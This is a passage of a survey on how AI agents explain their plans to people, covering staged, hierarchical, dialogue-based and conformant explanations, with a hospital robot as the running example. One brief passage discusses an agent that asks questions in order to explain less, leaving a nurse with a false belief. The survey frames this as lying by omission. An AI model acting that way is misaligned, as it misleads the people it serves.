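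In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from people how to order the parts of an explanation. Participants played a rescuer guiding a trapped person out of an earthquake-damaged office, and explained the changes to the building one at a time. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people are trying to achieve from their choices. After training on 66 responses, the method reproduced the order people chose in 23 of 27 new responses.

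Zakershahrak and colleagues then used a maze set in a damaged nuclear plant, where every fact was that a certain location is dangerous, so none could seem more urgent just because it concerned a fire. Features measuring changes in the plan's steps received weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the change in cost received only 0.04. They conclude that people replan while they listen instead of waiting for the end. But features describing where each danger lay relative to those already mentioned received weights of 0.35 to 0.41, so people may partly have been going through the dangers in order of their position on the map.

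New participants then played the person inside the maze and had to find a safe route. Each participant was told about the dangers one at a time, in one of three orders: the learned order, a random order, or by distance from the start.

| Order of the facts | Correct routes | Workload score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

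The learned order did best on both measures, and the difference in workload was statistically significant. The evidence on correct routes is weaker, because with three more mistakes the group with the learned order would have done no better than the group with the random order. The groups were also very uneven, and the researchers used only 87 of the 163 people they recruited, dropping those who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. A confusing order could easily push people past that limit, so the exclusions may have hidden some of the harm a bad order does.

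### Starting with the general point

Even when facts come in a good order, the listener still has to absorb all of them. Hierarchical explanation tries to reduce the number by starting with a general point and adding detail only where she needs it. *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) uses an earthquake scenario in which a power cut has switched on a PIN lock in one room and disabled the lift. The robot can mention the power cut and let the person work out the rest, or go on to explain the lock and the lift if the general point isn't enough. It learns which level of detail to use by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Similarly, the hospital robot could tell the nurse that "A and B are no good for the trolley this evening" and leave out the door and the lift.

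Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared this method with online and progressive explanation, using responses from 54 of the 68 people they recruited. Participants played the trapped person, predicted the next action after each explanation and judged whether the robot behaved as they expected. Three of the 36 actions were truly questionable.

| Method | Accuracy | Actions questioned | Average number of explanations |
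|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.944 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Online | 0.866 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Progressive | 0.775 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

People given hierarchical explanations questioned almost exactly the right number of actions. But they received fewer than half as many explanations, so the gain could have come from the hierarchy or from having fewer explanations. Comparing the online and progressive methods is fairer because both delivered about the same number of facts. Online explanation did better, which suggests that in this task, spreading the facts over the journey helped more than putting them in a good order.

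In *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), the content of the explanations differed less between groups. The study used a system that predicts house prices and takes no actions, and explained its predictions with simple multipliers, such as a certain number of dollars for each bathroom. Large houses needed different multipliers from ordinary ones. One group of participants saw a separate set for each type of house. Another saw a base set for ordinary houses and the amounts to add to it for large ones. For example, each extra thousand square feet was worth $95,000 in an ordinary house and $120,000 more than that in a large one. A third group saw one set of multipliers for all houses, and a fourth saw a new set for every house.

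The 160 participants then estimated the system's predictions without seeing the explanation. Those who had learned the base and its additions were about as accurate as those who had learned two separate sets, and faster. Bo and colleagues report that they and the group with a single set for all houses took an average of 47 seconds, against 56 seconds for the other two groups. Building on what people already knew saved effort but did not improve their understanding. The participants were probably better with numbers than most users, since another 336 people had failed the screening questions. The study supports designing the parts to build on one another, but it provides little evidence about when to deliver them, because participants saw large and ordinary houses in random order.

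A simple first explanation can mislead people who never see a fuller one. In their study of the mood-rating program, Springer and Whittaker found that 24% of those who preferred the overall rating liked it because they thought it took the context of their writing into account. But both versions only added up scores for individual words, and the word-by-word colouring made the program's mistakes visible. Springer and Whittaker still recommend starting simple, so that people can form a rough idea of how a system works, and giving more detail later. In the hospital robot example, the nurse could wrongly take "A and B are no good for the trolley" to mean that the whole east side of the building is shut.

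### What the agent still has to guess

All these ways of staging an explanation for a robot's plan rely on the agent's record of what the listener believes. The porter, for example, wrongly thinks that route C is closed. When he hears about the locked door, he expects the robot to take B, and he sees it set off in that direction. At the turning, he hears about the lift and concludes that no route is usable. The staged explanation fails because of the same false belief as the single message, but later, when the robot is halfway down the corridor.

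In one respect, staging requires the agent to predict more about the listener. A single message only has to leave her with the right picture at the end, whereas in a staged explanation the agent has to predict what she will expect at every step, assuming she took in each earlier part. If the nurse missed the message about the door because she was washing her hands, she will still be wondering why the robot didn't take route A when she hears about the lift.

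The agent could use the gaps between the parts to find out what the listener believes, though none of these methods does so. Zhang and Zakershahrak suggest that progressive explanations could help introduce dialogue by identifying where questions may come up. If the robot paused at the turning long enough for the porter to ask, "But isn't C closed?", it would learn of a belief that its planning had not revealed.

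## The case for letting the listener question and object

If the porter asked, "But isn't C closed?", the robot would learn of a mistake that its planning had missed. Supporters of interactive explanation expect such mistakes to be common. Only the listener can reveal what is unclear to her, and she often doesn't discover it until she tries to follow an explanation. So the agent should give an initial explanation, let her respond, and work out the rest with her.

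### Explanation as a joint activity

This view comes mostly from research on human conversation. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduced many computer scientists to that research. It describes explanation as a social process in which one person passes knowledge to another in conversation and fits it to what the other seems to believe.

Some linguists and computer scientists go further and argue that the two parties settle what needs explaining as they talk, and that it can change along the way. They object to the idea that the listener has a fixed gap in her knowledge, which a clever enough agent could identify before speaking. The nurse may start by asking why the robot isn't taking route A. Once she hears that the door locks at six, she may care more about whether somebody could unlock it for tomorrow's delivery. Even a robot with a perfect record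 of her beliefs at the start could have missed that question, because she didn't have it yet.

People rely heavily on such feedback when they give instructions. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych had one person tell another how to build Lego models. Pairs made eight times as many errors when the builder worked from a recording as when the two could monitor each other. A robot explaining its route has a harder job than someone giving Lego instructions, because a misplaced brick is easy to see, while the porter's misunderstanding of the robot's reasons may not show unless he speaks.

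In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue for interaction on the grounds that listeners may fill gaps in an explanation with wrong guesses. They call an explanation successful if nothing else the listener observes contradicts the picture of the system it gives her. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, and a bump then throws it off the road and into a wall. Someone told only that the car was speeding might guess that its software ignores speed limits, and later be puzzled to see it slow down at another sign.

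Jacovi and colleagues treat such a contradiction as a normal step in explaining. The listener revises her picture, compares it with more of the system's behaviour and revises it again, so "explanation in its ideal form is interactive". This is a good argument for several rounds, but she could go through some of them just by watching the car. She could also meet their standard with a false theory, as long as nothing she happens to see contradicts it.

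### The moves in a reconciling dialogue

An agent that lets the listener question and object needs rules for who may say what, and when. *DR-HAI* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, sets out such rules for a process called dialectical reconciliation. This is model reconciliation without the assumption that the agent knows the listener's model in advance.

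As before, K_R is the agent's knowledge and K_E is the listener's understanding of that knowledge. Each is a knowledge base, meaning a finite set of statements, and K_E may be empty. Neither party can inspect the other's knowledge base, but both can consult a log of everything they have said.

They exchange arguments, each consisting of a claim and the premises that prove it. The premises must not contradict one another, and none may be superfluous. A counterargument is one whose premises can't all be true together with those of the argument it attacks. There are four moves:

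| Move | Who can make it | When it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Listener | The agent has mentioned the statement, she hasn't asked about it before, and her own knowledge doesn't imply it |
| Support | Agent | She has just queried the statement, and the agent has an argument for it that it hasn't yet given |
| Refute | Either | The other party has put the statement forward, and the speaker has an unused counterargument |
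| Understand | Either | The speaker has no other move left |

The listener starts by asking about the agent's decision, and the two then take turns. She objects if she can and asks a question if she can't. If she can do neither, she makes the "understand" move, which ends the dialogue. If she has just asked about a statement, the agent supports it, and if she has objected, the agent tries to refute her objection.

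Earlier versions of the framework call the last move "agree-to-disagree", which makes the difference from persuasion clearer. In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to get the other to accept a claim. An explanation dialogue can end with the listener still thinking the decision is wrong, provided she understands why the agent made it.

A shorter paper with the same title, *DR-HAI* by Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, adds that understanding the agent's reasons can help users find errors in its model. Suppose the nurse has seen a spill on route C. Once she hears why the robot chose C, she can tell that the spill is missing from its model. The formal rules let her object that C is blocked, and the robot can reply with a counterargument or run out of replies, but no move changes its model or its plan. In a hospital, the robot would also need a move for accepting a correction and replanning.

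Other researchers use argument dialogues to explain why a database that contradicts itself still gives a particular answer. The thesis *Formalizing and Studying Dialectical Explanations* proposes a one-shot explanation, which presents a set of arguments for or against the answer, and two kinds of dialogue. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) develops dialogues that can also handle contradictions involving more than two statements.

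### Nine moves about route C

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate their rules with an example that uses only letters. The example fits the porter well if he has a reason to think route C is closed. Suppose builders have been working there, the building manager has to sign off the work before the corridor reopens, and the porter believes the manager is away. In the table, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

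| Robot's knowledge (K_R) | Porter's knowledge (K_E) |
|---|---|
| a: the door on route A is locked | e: route C is closed |
| b: the lift on route B can't take the trolley | e → ¬c: if C is closed, it is the wrong choice |
| a ∧ b → c: if both are true, C is the right choice | i: the manager is away |
| f: the manager has signed off the work | i → ¬f: if the manager is away, the work isn't signed off |
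| f → h: if it is signed off, the work is finished | |
| h: the work is finished | |
| h → ¬e: if it is finished, C isn't closed | |

The porter asks why C is the right choice (move 1), and the robot tells him about the door and the lift (move 2). He objects that C is closed (move 3). The robot replies that it isn't, because the work there is finished (move 4). He asks how the robot knows (move 5), and it answers that the manager has signed off the work (move 6). He objects that the manager is away, so this can't be true (move 7). The robot and then the porter make the "understand" move (moves 8 and 9), which ends the dialogue.

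The robot learned at move 3 that the porter had a false belief, and at move 7 one of the reasons behind it. A planned explanation would have uncovered neither. But the robot and the porter still disagree about the manager, and the robot never answered the porter's last objection. A strict reading of the rules would allow a few more moves. For example, the porter could query f, but the robot has no further evidence and could only repeat that the manager has signed off the work.

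A real porter wouldn't speak in formulas, and Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes perfect communication. They suggest having a language model put the arguments into ordinary sentences while the logical framework chooses them. They considered language models' reasoning too unreliable to use alone. Models reason far better now than they did in 2023, but the framework still has the advantage that every argument the robot gives comes from an explicit knowledge base that someone can check.

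### Why every dialogue counts as a success

Vasileiou and colleagues prove two theorems about these dialogues. The first is that every dialogue ends. Both knowledge bases are finite and neither party may repeat a move, so they eventually run out of moves. They can't get stuck before the dialogue ends, because "understand" becomes available exactly when the other moves are not.

The second theorem is that every dialogue that ends is successful, meaning that the decision follows from the listener's knowledge once she has updated it. This sounds like a strong guarantee, but it depends on how she updates. If p(A) stands for the premises of an argument A that the agent has given, her new knowledge base is

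(K_E ∪ p(A)) \ γ

where γ is a smallest set of her old beliefs that she has to drop to avoid a contradiction. In other words, she accepts whatever the agent has said, and if it conflicts with something she believed before, her old belief gives way.

The porter makes these updates at the end of the dialogue, starting with the robot's latest argument. He accepts that the manager has signed off the work and that it is therefore finished. This contradicts what he believed, so he drops the rule that the manager can't sign off work while away. He then accepts that the corridor is open if the work is finished, so he drops his belief that C is closed. Finally, he accepts the robot's original argument about the door and the lift, and it follows that C is the right choice.

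The second theorem follows almost immediately from this. The decision follows from the robot's knowledge, so the robot's first answer contains a complete proof of it. A listener who adopts the premises of that proof and drops whatever conflicts with them must reach the same conclusion. The dialogue would therefore have counted as a success if it had stopped at move 2, or if the robot had sent the same argument in a single message, and the porter's unanswered objection doesn't affect that result.

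The update rule is easier to defend if K_E contains only the porter's beliefs about what the robot knows, as the definition says. When the robot reports that the manager has signed off the work, the porter can reasonably conclude that the robot thinks so, even if he disagrees. But at move 7 he uses K_E to object, which makes sense only if it also contains his own beliefs. If the framework kept these two sets of beliefs separate, he could understand the robot's reasons correctly and still believe that C is closed. This would fit the aim of understanding without agreement better than the current rule does.

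*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how people resolve everyday contradictions. In one example, people are told that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and that a certain person is worried yet concentrates easily. In the first experiment, 62 people explained such contradictions, and 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed or rejected the general rule rather than the particular fact. In the second, 60 people received an explanation and then revised the statements, and the figure was 86%.

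The researchers call these revisions non-minimal because a general rule carries more information than a single fact. But they note that standard theories of belief revision allow either choice. The update rule in the dialogue framework does too, so the porter could equally well have dropped his belief that the manager is away. The explanations in the second experiment also described exceptions to the rule, such as people who cope well with worry, and so steered participants towards changing it.

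The third experiment is a better test of minimal revision. The researchers replaced each general rule with several specific statements and counted how many of them another 60 people changed. In 67% of cases, people changed more than they had to. On average, they changed 2.14 and 2.87 statements in the two kinds of problem where one change was enough, and 3.81 where two were enough. By analogy, the porter might stop believing both that the manager is away and that absent managers can't sign off work. An agent that assumed he had made the smallest possible revision would then be wrong about what he believes.

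Because all three experiments were designed so that participants would accept the new information, they can't show how often a listener accepts what an agent says. Vasileiou's dissertation, *Explainable Decision-Making* (2025), includes the dialogue framework and also explores ways of revising beliefs that are closer to how people reason.

### Scoring what the listener has learned

Since every dialogue counts as a success, Vasileiou and colleagues need another way to compare dialogue with a single message. They score how similar the listener's knowledge has become to the agent's:

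Σ = ½ · 2|K_E ∩ K_R| / (|K_E| + |K_R|) + ½ · 2|E_E ∩ E_R| / (|E_E| + |E_R|)

The first half compares the statements in the two knowledge bases, and the second half compares E_E and E_R, the simple facts that follow from each. The score runs from 0, when the knowledge bases have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. The robot has seven statements, from which six simple facts follow (a, b, c, f, h and ¬e).

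In the comparison, the single message gives the porter the robot's argument about the door and the lift, and it also removes his belief that C is closed.

| Porter's knowledge | Statements (shared with the robot) | Facts that follow (shared) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 0 |
| After the single message | 6 (3) | 5 (3) | 0.50 |
| The same, counting ¬e | 6 (3) | 6 (4) | 0.56 |
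| After the dialogue | 9 (7) | 7 (6) | 0.90 |

Vasileiou and colleagues score the single message at 0.50 (0.48 in the first version of the paper, which scored the dialogue at 0.86). But this score doesn't count the porter's new ability to infer that C isn't closed (¬e). He can infer this because he still believes that C would be the wrong choice if it were closed, and he has accepted that it is the right choice. Counting ¬e raises the score to 0.56.

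The dialogue still scores much higher, but only because it contained more information. The porter had already accepted the decision after the single message, which counts as success in the framework. The dialogue also told him about the builders and the manager, and by the end the robot had given him all seven statements in its knowledge base. If the robot had put all seven into one message and he had accepted them in the same way, he would also have scored 0.90.

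The score also depends on the order in which he updates. Suppose he took in the robot's arguments in the order he heard them and stopped as soon as he could derive the two things he had asked about, that C is the right choice and that the work is finished. He would score only 0.72 after the same nine moves, because he would stop before accepting that the manager had signed off the work. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better understanding. Even after the full dialogue, he loses points for believing that a closed corridor is the wrong choice, a sensible belief that isn't in the robot's knowledge base.

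### Simulated dialogues

Vasileiou and colleagues used the same score in simulations where a program played both parts. They generated random knowledge bases of a few hundred to tens of thousands of statements, and varied how much of the listener's knowledge conflicted with the agent's. Each dialogue started from a decision that followed from the agent's knowledge but not from the listener's.

Dialogue raised the similarity score by more than a single message in all but two combinations of number of statements and level of conflict. At the highest level of conflict, dialogue raised the score by 9.95% and a single message by 9.10% with 200 statements. With 80,000 statements, the gains were 39.3% for dialogue and 19.5% for a single message. The single message did better with 2,000 statements at the lowest level of conflict (0.83% against 0.53%) and with 20,000 at the next level up (0.75% against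 0.10%). The dialogues in those two cases were short, with five and nine moves.

This comparison favours dialogue for the same reason as the worked example. The single messages came from an earlier solver by Vasileiou and colleagues, which looks for the smallest set of statements from which the decision follows. The simulations therefore compared a method designed to use as few statements as possible with one that continues until nobody has anything to add, and scored both on how much of the agent's knowledge reached the listener. A fairer baseline would be a single message containing as many statements as the dialogue.

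The simulated listeners also never quit a dialogue for being too long. The longest dialogue for 80,000 statements took 155 moves, and the researchers counted only computing time, which was under three minutes. If each move took ten seconds of a person's time, the dialogue would last about 26 minutes, long enough for the nurse to walk to the pharmacy and back.

### The Roomie experiment

Vasileiou and colleagues also tested dialogue with people. They recruited 100 participants online, all with at least an undergraduate education, and 97 completed the study. Participants read a story about setting up Roomie, a cleaning robot they had bought a month earlier. A red icon indicated that Roomie was disconnected from the internet, but its app said it was connected, the cable was secure, and a flashing light suggested that the internet port was in use.

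Everyone began with the question "Why are you disconnected?" One group received a single explanation from the solver, based on the assumption that they knew the story. The other group could then challenge Roomie's answers by choosing from four prepared questions, and could stop at any time. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test. The correct answers were that Roomie had a hardware lock, its licence had expired, its battery was low (hence the flashing light), and the app was out of date.

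| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 49 | 0.30 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 |
| Dialogue, asked one question | 11 | 1.18 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 |

Average satisfaction was 3.56 out of 5 with dialogue and 2.94 with the single message (the latter figure is from the paper's first version). The gap in test scores was much larger. People who got almost everything wrong still rated the explanation close to the middle of the scale.

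The gap in test scores is huge, but the single-message group's score of 0.30 is strangely low. Each question had four options, so random guessing would average 1.0. The group must have favored particular wrong answers, and the story made some of them plausible. It suggested that the flashing light meant the port was in use, and "Internet port was in use" was one of the wrong options. Another was that the app showed Roomie as connected because it really was connected. Someone who knew only the story would probably have chosen both.

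The message very likely left out most of the four tested facts, since one that clearly stated them all could hardly have produced such a score. The solver searched for the smallest explanation of the lost connection, which may not have required mentioning the battery or the app. The prepared questions let people in the dialogue group find out about the other problems. The study is good evidence that a minimal message can leave people badly informed about anything beyond the question it answers. It can't show that dialogue helped in any way other than by providing more information. Showing that would take an experiment that gives both groups the same facts. Four sentences listing Roomie's four problems might have worked as well as the dialogue, and participants could have read them in a few seconds.

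The scores within the dialogue group fit this explanation. The 11 people who asked one question averaged 1.18 correct answers, and the 37 who asked more averaged 3.02. But participants chose when to stop, so the difference doesn't reliably measure what further questions add. Those who carried on may have been more careful readers, or keener to earn the two-dollar bonus for correct answers. Those who stopped after one question could see the other questions and didn't have to think of any themselves, whereas the porter would have to at the turning for route B.

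## Whether the agent knows what the listener is missing

As the porter's case showed, a single message can fail because of one small discrepancy that the agent doesn't know about. The size of a discrepancy is separate from how much the agent knows about it, and a question helps mainly by improving the agent's knowledge.

Suppose the robot has to justify its plan for a whole night's round, which depends on 40 facts about doors, lifts and corridors. A temporary nurse who started this evening knows none of them. A porter who has worked in the building for twenty years knows 39, but his belief about the other is out of date, and the robot can't tell which one it is.

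| Listener | Facts missing or wrong | Listener models the robot has to consider | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary nurse | 40 | 1 | Tell her all 40, in one long message or in stages |
| Long-serving porter | 1 | 40 | Ask him which part of the plan looks wrong |

The robot has a lot to explain to the nurse, but it already knows what to say. It doesn't know what the long-serving porter is missing, so it has to find that out, even though one sentence will then be enough.

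The hypothesis that a large discrepancy calls for dialogue still works as a rule of thumb, because when the discrepancy is large, the agent is often also unsure what the listener is missing. If the robot can't tell which of 40 facts the nurse knows, there are 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. A long explanation also adds uncertainty, because the nurse will miss or misunderstand some of the 40 facts and the robot can't be sure which.

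### One message for every possible listener

An agent that is unsure about its listener can still explain something in one turn. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives the example of three housemates and a wet floor. Bob knows about the hole in the roof but slept through the rain. Tom came home in the rain but was away when the others found the hole. Mary tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole, and each man can then work out why the floor is wet.

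Shvo and colleagues say that a statement explains something to a person if, after revising their beliefs to fit the statement, the person believes the thing explained and their beliefs are still consistent. The same statement can therefore explain the wet floor to one man and not to the other. If Mary mixed them up, she would tell Bob about a hole he had already seen, and he would still wonder where the water came from. She could avoid this by telling both men about the rain and the hole. Each would then spend a second or two hearing something he already knew.

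Sreedharan and colleagues call this kind of message a conformant explanation. It is a single set of corrections after which the agent's plan is the best one in every model the listener might have. To find it, the agent marks each item in its record of the listener as certain or merely possible, and gives every possible item a probability. With k possible items there are 2ᵏ candidate models. The probability of a model M, written P(M), is the product of the probabilities of its items being present or absent. The robustness of an explanation E is the total probability of the listeners for whom it works:

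R(E) = the sum of P(M) over every M in which E makes the agent's plan the best one

A conformant explanation has R(E) = 1.

Suppose the hospital robot meets someone it knows little about. It estimates a 50% chance that she knows about the locked door, a 20% chance that she knows about the lift, and a 90% chance that she believes route C is open. She will see that C is the best route only if she ends up believing all three.

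| Message | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 |
| The door | 0.18 |
| The lift | 0.45 |
| The door and the lift | 0.90 |
| The door, the lift and that C is open | 1.00 |

Only the last message is conformant, meaning that it works whichever of the three facts the listener is missing. The message before it leaves one listener in ten in the porter's position, and adding half a sentence would give them what they need. The drawback is repetition, since on these figures the average listener already knows 1.6 of the 3 facts.

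The problem grows quickly with longer plans. Suppose a round depends on 40 corridors being open, and each member of staff is 99% likely to be right about any one of them. The chance that a listener is right about all 40 is only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If the robot leaves them all unmentioned, as it reasonably might, a third of the staff would have at least one wrong belief that makes the plan look impossible. A conformant message would have to list every corridor.

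Sreedharan and colleagues found that an agent can check a message against just two listeners instead of every possible one, of which there may be millions. The most permissive listener believes everything that would make the goal easier to reach, and the strictest believes everything that would make it harder. If the agent's plan is the best one for the permissive listener and at least possible for the strict one, it is the best for everybody in between. In the hospital, the permissive listener thinks all three routes are usable, so the robot has to mention the door and the lift. The strict listener thinks that C is closed, so the robot has to say that it is open. This gives the same three facts as the table, without checking all eight listeners.

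In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, a rescue robot is unsure what its commander believes about four things: whether each of two paths is usable, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether clearing rubble takes hands. The commander could therefore hold any of sixteen sets of beliefs. One explanation works for all of them, which is that the robot can't use its hands, clearing rubble takes hands, and one of the paths is not as the commander may think. The real commander already knew that clearing rubble takes hands, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such repetition can annoy people and lower their trust in the robot. They suggest penalizing statements about uncertain points in the search, so that the agent prefers facts it is sure the listener lacks. Sometimes no explanation can be built from those facts alone, and then the agent has to risk telling the listener something they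 already know, or ask.

A robustness of 1 covers only the listeners the agent has considered. If the robot had not considered that someone might think C was closed, it would calculate a robustness of 1 for "the door and the lift", and the porter would be as puzzled as before.

### When asking is cheaper than telling

Sreedharan and colleagues also describe conditional explanations, which mix statements with questions. A conditional explanation is a policy, a rule for choosing the agent's next move based on what it currently believes about the listener. At each step, the agent either corrects the listener's model or asks whether she believes a certain thing, and each answer rules out some of the models she might have. The agent stops when its plan is the best one in every model that remains.

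In the rescue example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She says yes. The robot works out that its plan is now the best in every model she could have, so it explains nothing further, having asked one question instead of sending a three-part message. Sreedharan and colleagues note that if she had said the path was free, the robot would have had to go back to the full message.

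The wording of the robot's question weakens the example, because asking the commander whether she is aware that a path has collapsed tells her that it has. If the path really has collapsed and she trusts the robot, she will believe it has whether she answers yes or no. The robot could have stated the fact without asking her to reply.

If a question takes as much effort as a statement, asking whether a listener knows a single fact saves no effort over telling her. For example, asking "Do you know that the door on route A is locked?" takes at least as much effort on average as saying "The door on route A is locked." Let p be the chance that she already knows the fact, and count each question or statement as one unit of effort. Telling her takes 1 unit. Asking takes 1 unit, plus another with probability 1 − p, when she doesn't know and the agent has to tell her. The expected total for asking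 is therefore 2 − p, which is never less than 1.

The sum changes if one answer can settle several facts. Suppose the robot has n facts to tell, and the listener either knows them all or knows none. Telling her everything costs n, while asking first costs 1 + (1 − p)n on average. Asking is cheaper when

p > 1/n

If the robot has a dozen facts to explain about last month's building work, it should first ask "Were you here last month?" when the chance of a yes is above about 8%. If it has only one fact to explain, asking is never worthwhile, because the chance would have to exceed 100%. This assumes that the nurse knows either all of the facts or none of them. If she was here last month but worked on another floor, her yes will mislead the robot into thinking she knows them.

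The exchange is even shorter when the listener can name the gap. The long-serving porter is wrong about one fact in 40, and a conformant message would need all 40. The robot could find the wrong belief with at most six yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities, such as "Is it something on the east side?" It could find it with one question, "What looks wrong to you?", if the porter can say. That question also works for beliefs the robot never imagined, which prepared questions would not cover. For the three-route trip, "Which route did you expect?" is nearly as good. A nurse who answers "B" shows that she has ruled out A and is probably missing only the fact about the lift.

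The agent chooses its questions by searching a tree with a branch for each possible answer. If both branches counted in full, the search would reject the rescue robot's question, because one of the answers would still require the whole message. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore score a question by the communication its shorter branch requires plus a fraction γ of what its longer branch requires. With γ near 0, the agent gives little weight to the possibility of getting the less convenient answer. This seems cruder than necessary, since the agent already has probabilities for what the listener believes and could weight each branch by how likely its answer is.

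They also describe a quicker method. The agent guesses what the listener believes, finds a message that would work if the guesses were right, and then checks only those guesses. For example, the hospital robot could plan to mention the door and the lift, but first ask the porter whether he thinks C is open.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge an ethical problem with asking questions in order to explain less. The agent is exploiting gaps in the listener's knowledge, which they write could amount to lying by omission. Suppose a nurse wrongly believes that a burst pipe has flooded routes A and B. When the robot asks which routes are usable, she answers "only C", so it has nothing to explain. But she still holds the false belief, and tomorrow she may send somebody without a trolley the long way round.

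### The league problem

The information theorist Alon Orlitsky used a puzzle about a sports league to study how much communication a question can save at most. Rajsbaum (2021) works through the puzzle in *Alice and Bob Communication Complexity and Privacy under dependent inputs*. The listener knows which two teams played a match and wants to learn which one won. The speaker knows the winner but not the team it beat.

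Suppose the league has 256 teams, each with its own eight-digit binary number. If the speaker sends only one message, that message has to identify the winner among all 256. Two teams can't share a message, because if those two had played, the listener couldn't tell which had won. So the message takes 8 bits.

The listener can do better by speaking first. She compares her two teams' numbers and finds the first digit where they differ. If the teams are 10010100 and 10110101, this is the third digit. She sends its position, which takes 3 bits because there are eight positions. The speaker replies with the winner's digit in that position, which takes 1 bit. In this example, a reply of 1 means the second team won.

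| What the speaker can do | Bits sent, 256 teams | Bits sent, about a million teams |
|---|---|---|
| Send one message, knowing who played | 1 | 1 |
| Send one message, not knowing who played | 8 | 20 |
| Hear a question, then reply | 4 | 6 |

In every row, the listener lacks the same amount of information, because she only needs to know which of two possible winners won. The rows differ in whether the speaker knows, or can find out, which two they are. The listener's question works like the nurse's "why C and not A?", from which the robot learns which contrast matters to the nurse.

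Orlitsky also proved that an exchange needs at least about the logarithm of the number of bits a single message needs, so no problem favours questions more than the league problem does. One question and one reply never need more than about four times as many bits as the best longer conversation. In "balanced" problems, where the two parties are roughly equally unsure about each other, a single message needs at most about twice the minimum number of bits for any exchange. The league problem is far from balanced, because the listener has only two possible winners to consider while the speaker has 255 possible opponents.

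A speaker can sometimes send a shorter message because of what the listener already knows, even without knowing exactly what that is. Suppose there are five rooms in a ring, and the listener knows that a fault is in one of two neighbouring rooms. The speaker knows which room has the fault and that the listener is choosing between neighbours, but not which pair. If they agree to label the rooms 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 around the ring, neighbours always have different labels, so the label is enough for the listener to identify the room. Sending one of three labels takes 2 bits, while naming one of five rooms takes 3.

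These numbers do not measure human effort. The 8-bit message is a team's name, which anyone can say in a second, while the 4-bit exchange requires two people to convert team names into binary. Asking the question would save four bits but take half a minute longer. The theory also assumes that both parties agreed on a code beforehand and that the listener is never mistaken about what she knows.

The last assumption matters most for explanation. Suppose the listener is wrong about who played, and neither of the two teams she has in mind won. The speaker's 1-bit reply will still pick out one of them, leaving her sure of a false result. If she had heard the winner's full name, she would have noticed that something was wrong. The extra bits in the longer message can therefore expose false beliefs that a reply fitted to her question would leave uncorrected. A robot that answers the porter's questions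 as briefly as possible also risks leaving the porter's false beliefs uncorrected.

### Teaching an unknown learner

The league problem concerns a single fact. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) asked a similar question about teaching a rule through examples. The teacher can't see how their "black-box" learner represents the examples or which rules it considers.

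A made-up case illustrates their main construction. A teacher wants to pass on a rule for approving applications. Each application has three scores, which are either all positive (approve) or all negative (refuse). The applications are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and the same three with minus signs. The learner looks at only one score and picks a cut-off for it, and the teacher doesn't know which score the learner uses.

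If the teacher knew that the learner used the second score, two examples would be enough: (2, 1, 3) and its negative, whose second scores of 1 and −1 are closest to the true cut-off at zero. If the teacher doesn't know this and leaves out (2, 1, 3), a learner that uses the second score will see approved applications with second scores of only 2 and 3. It may then set its cut-off at 1.5 and refuse the application that the teacher left out. Leaving out any of the other five examples could cause a similar mistake, so a teacher who can't interact has to show all six. With 100 scores, the teacher would have to show 200 examples instead of two.

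Dasgupta and colleagues then let the teacher interact. After each batch of examples, the learner produces its current rule, and the teacher tests that rule on every case and picks the next examples from its mistakes. They prove that the average number of examples is at most

(1 + t log₂ 2m)(ln N + ln 1/δ)

where t is the number of examples that would suffice if the teacher knew the learner, m is the number of cases, N is the number of rules that the learner might consider, and δ is the accepted chance that teaching takes more rounds than promised. Take t = 2 and δ = 0.1, and allow for m + 1 possible cut-offs. For 200 cases, the guarantee is then about 139 examples, which isn't much better than showing all 200. For two million cases, it is about 754.

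Experiments with real learning programs support this. On an artificial set of 4,000 points, the interactive teacher needed 19 examples, in five batches, to bring the learner within a percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it needed 4,445.

The teacher gives fewer examples but asks more quiz questions, because it tests the learner on every case in every round. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that some such burden is unavoidable, since the learner might be wrong about only one case, and the teacher can't rule this out without testing or teaching each one. For this reason, they say their method suits machines better than people. The long-serving porter is a learner who could have just one fact wrong. A robot that could only quiz him on one fact at a time would have to go through all 40, and he would probably rather be told them. Unlike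 their learner, he can also object before anyone asks.

In a variant, the learner can also answer that it is unsure, and the teacher gives examples only for the cases where it gives that answer. Dasgupta and colleagues consider this less realistic for people. The learner has to know exactly which cases its examples leave open, but someone with a false belief usually feels sure of it.

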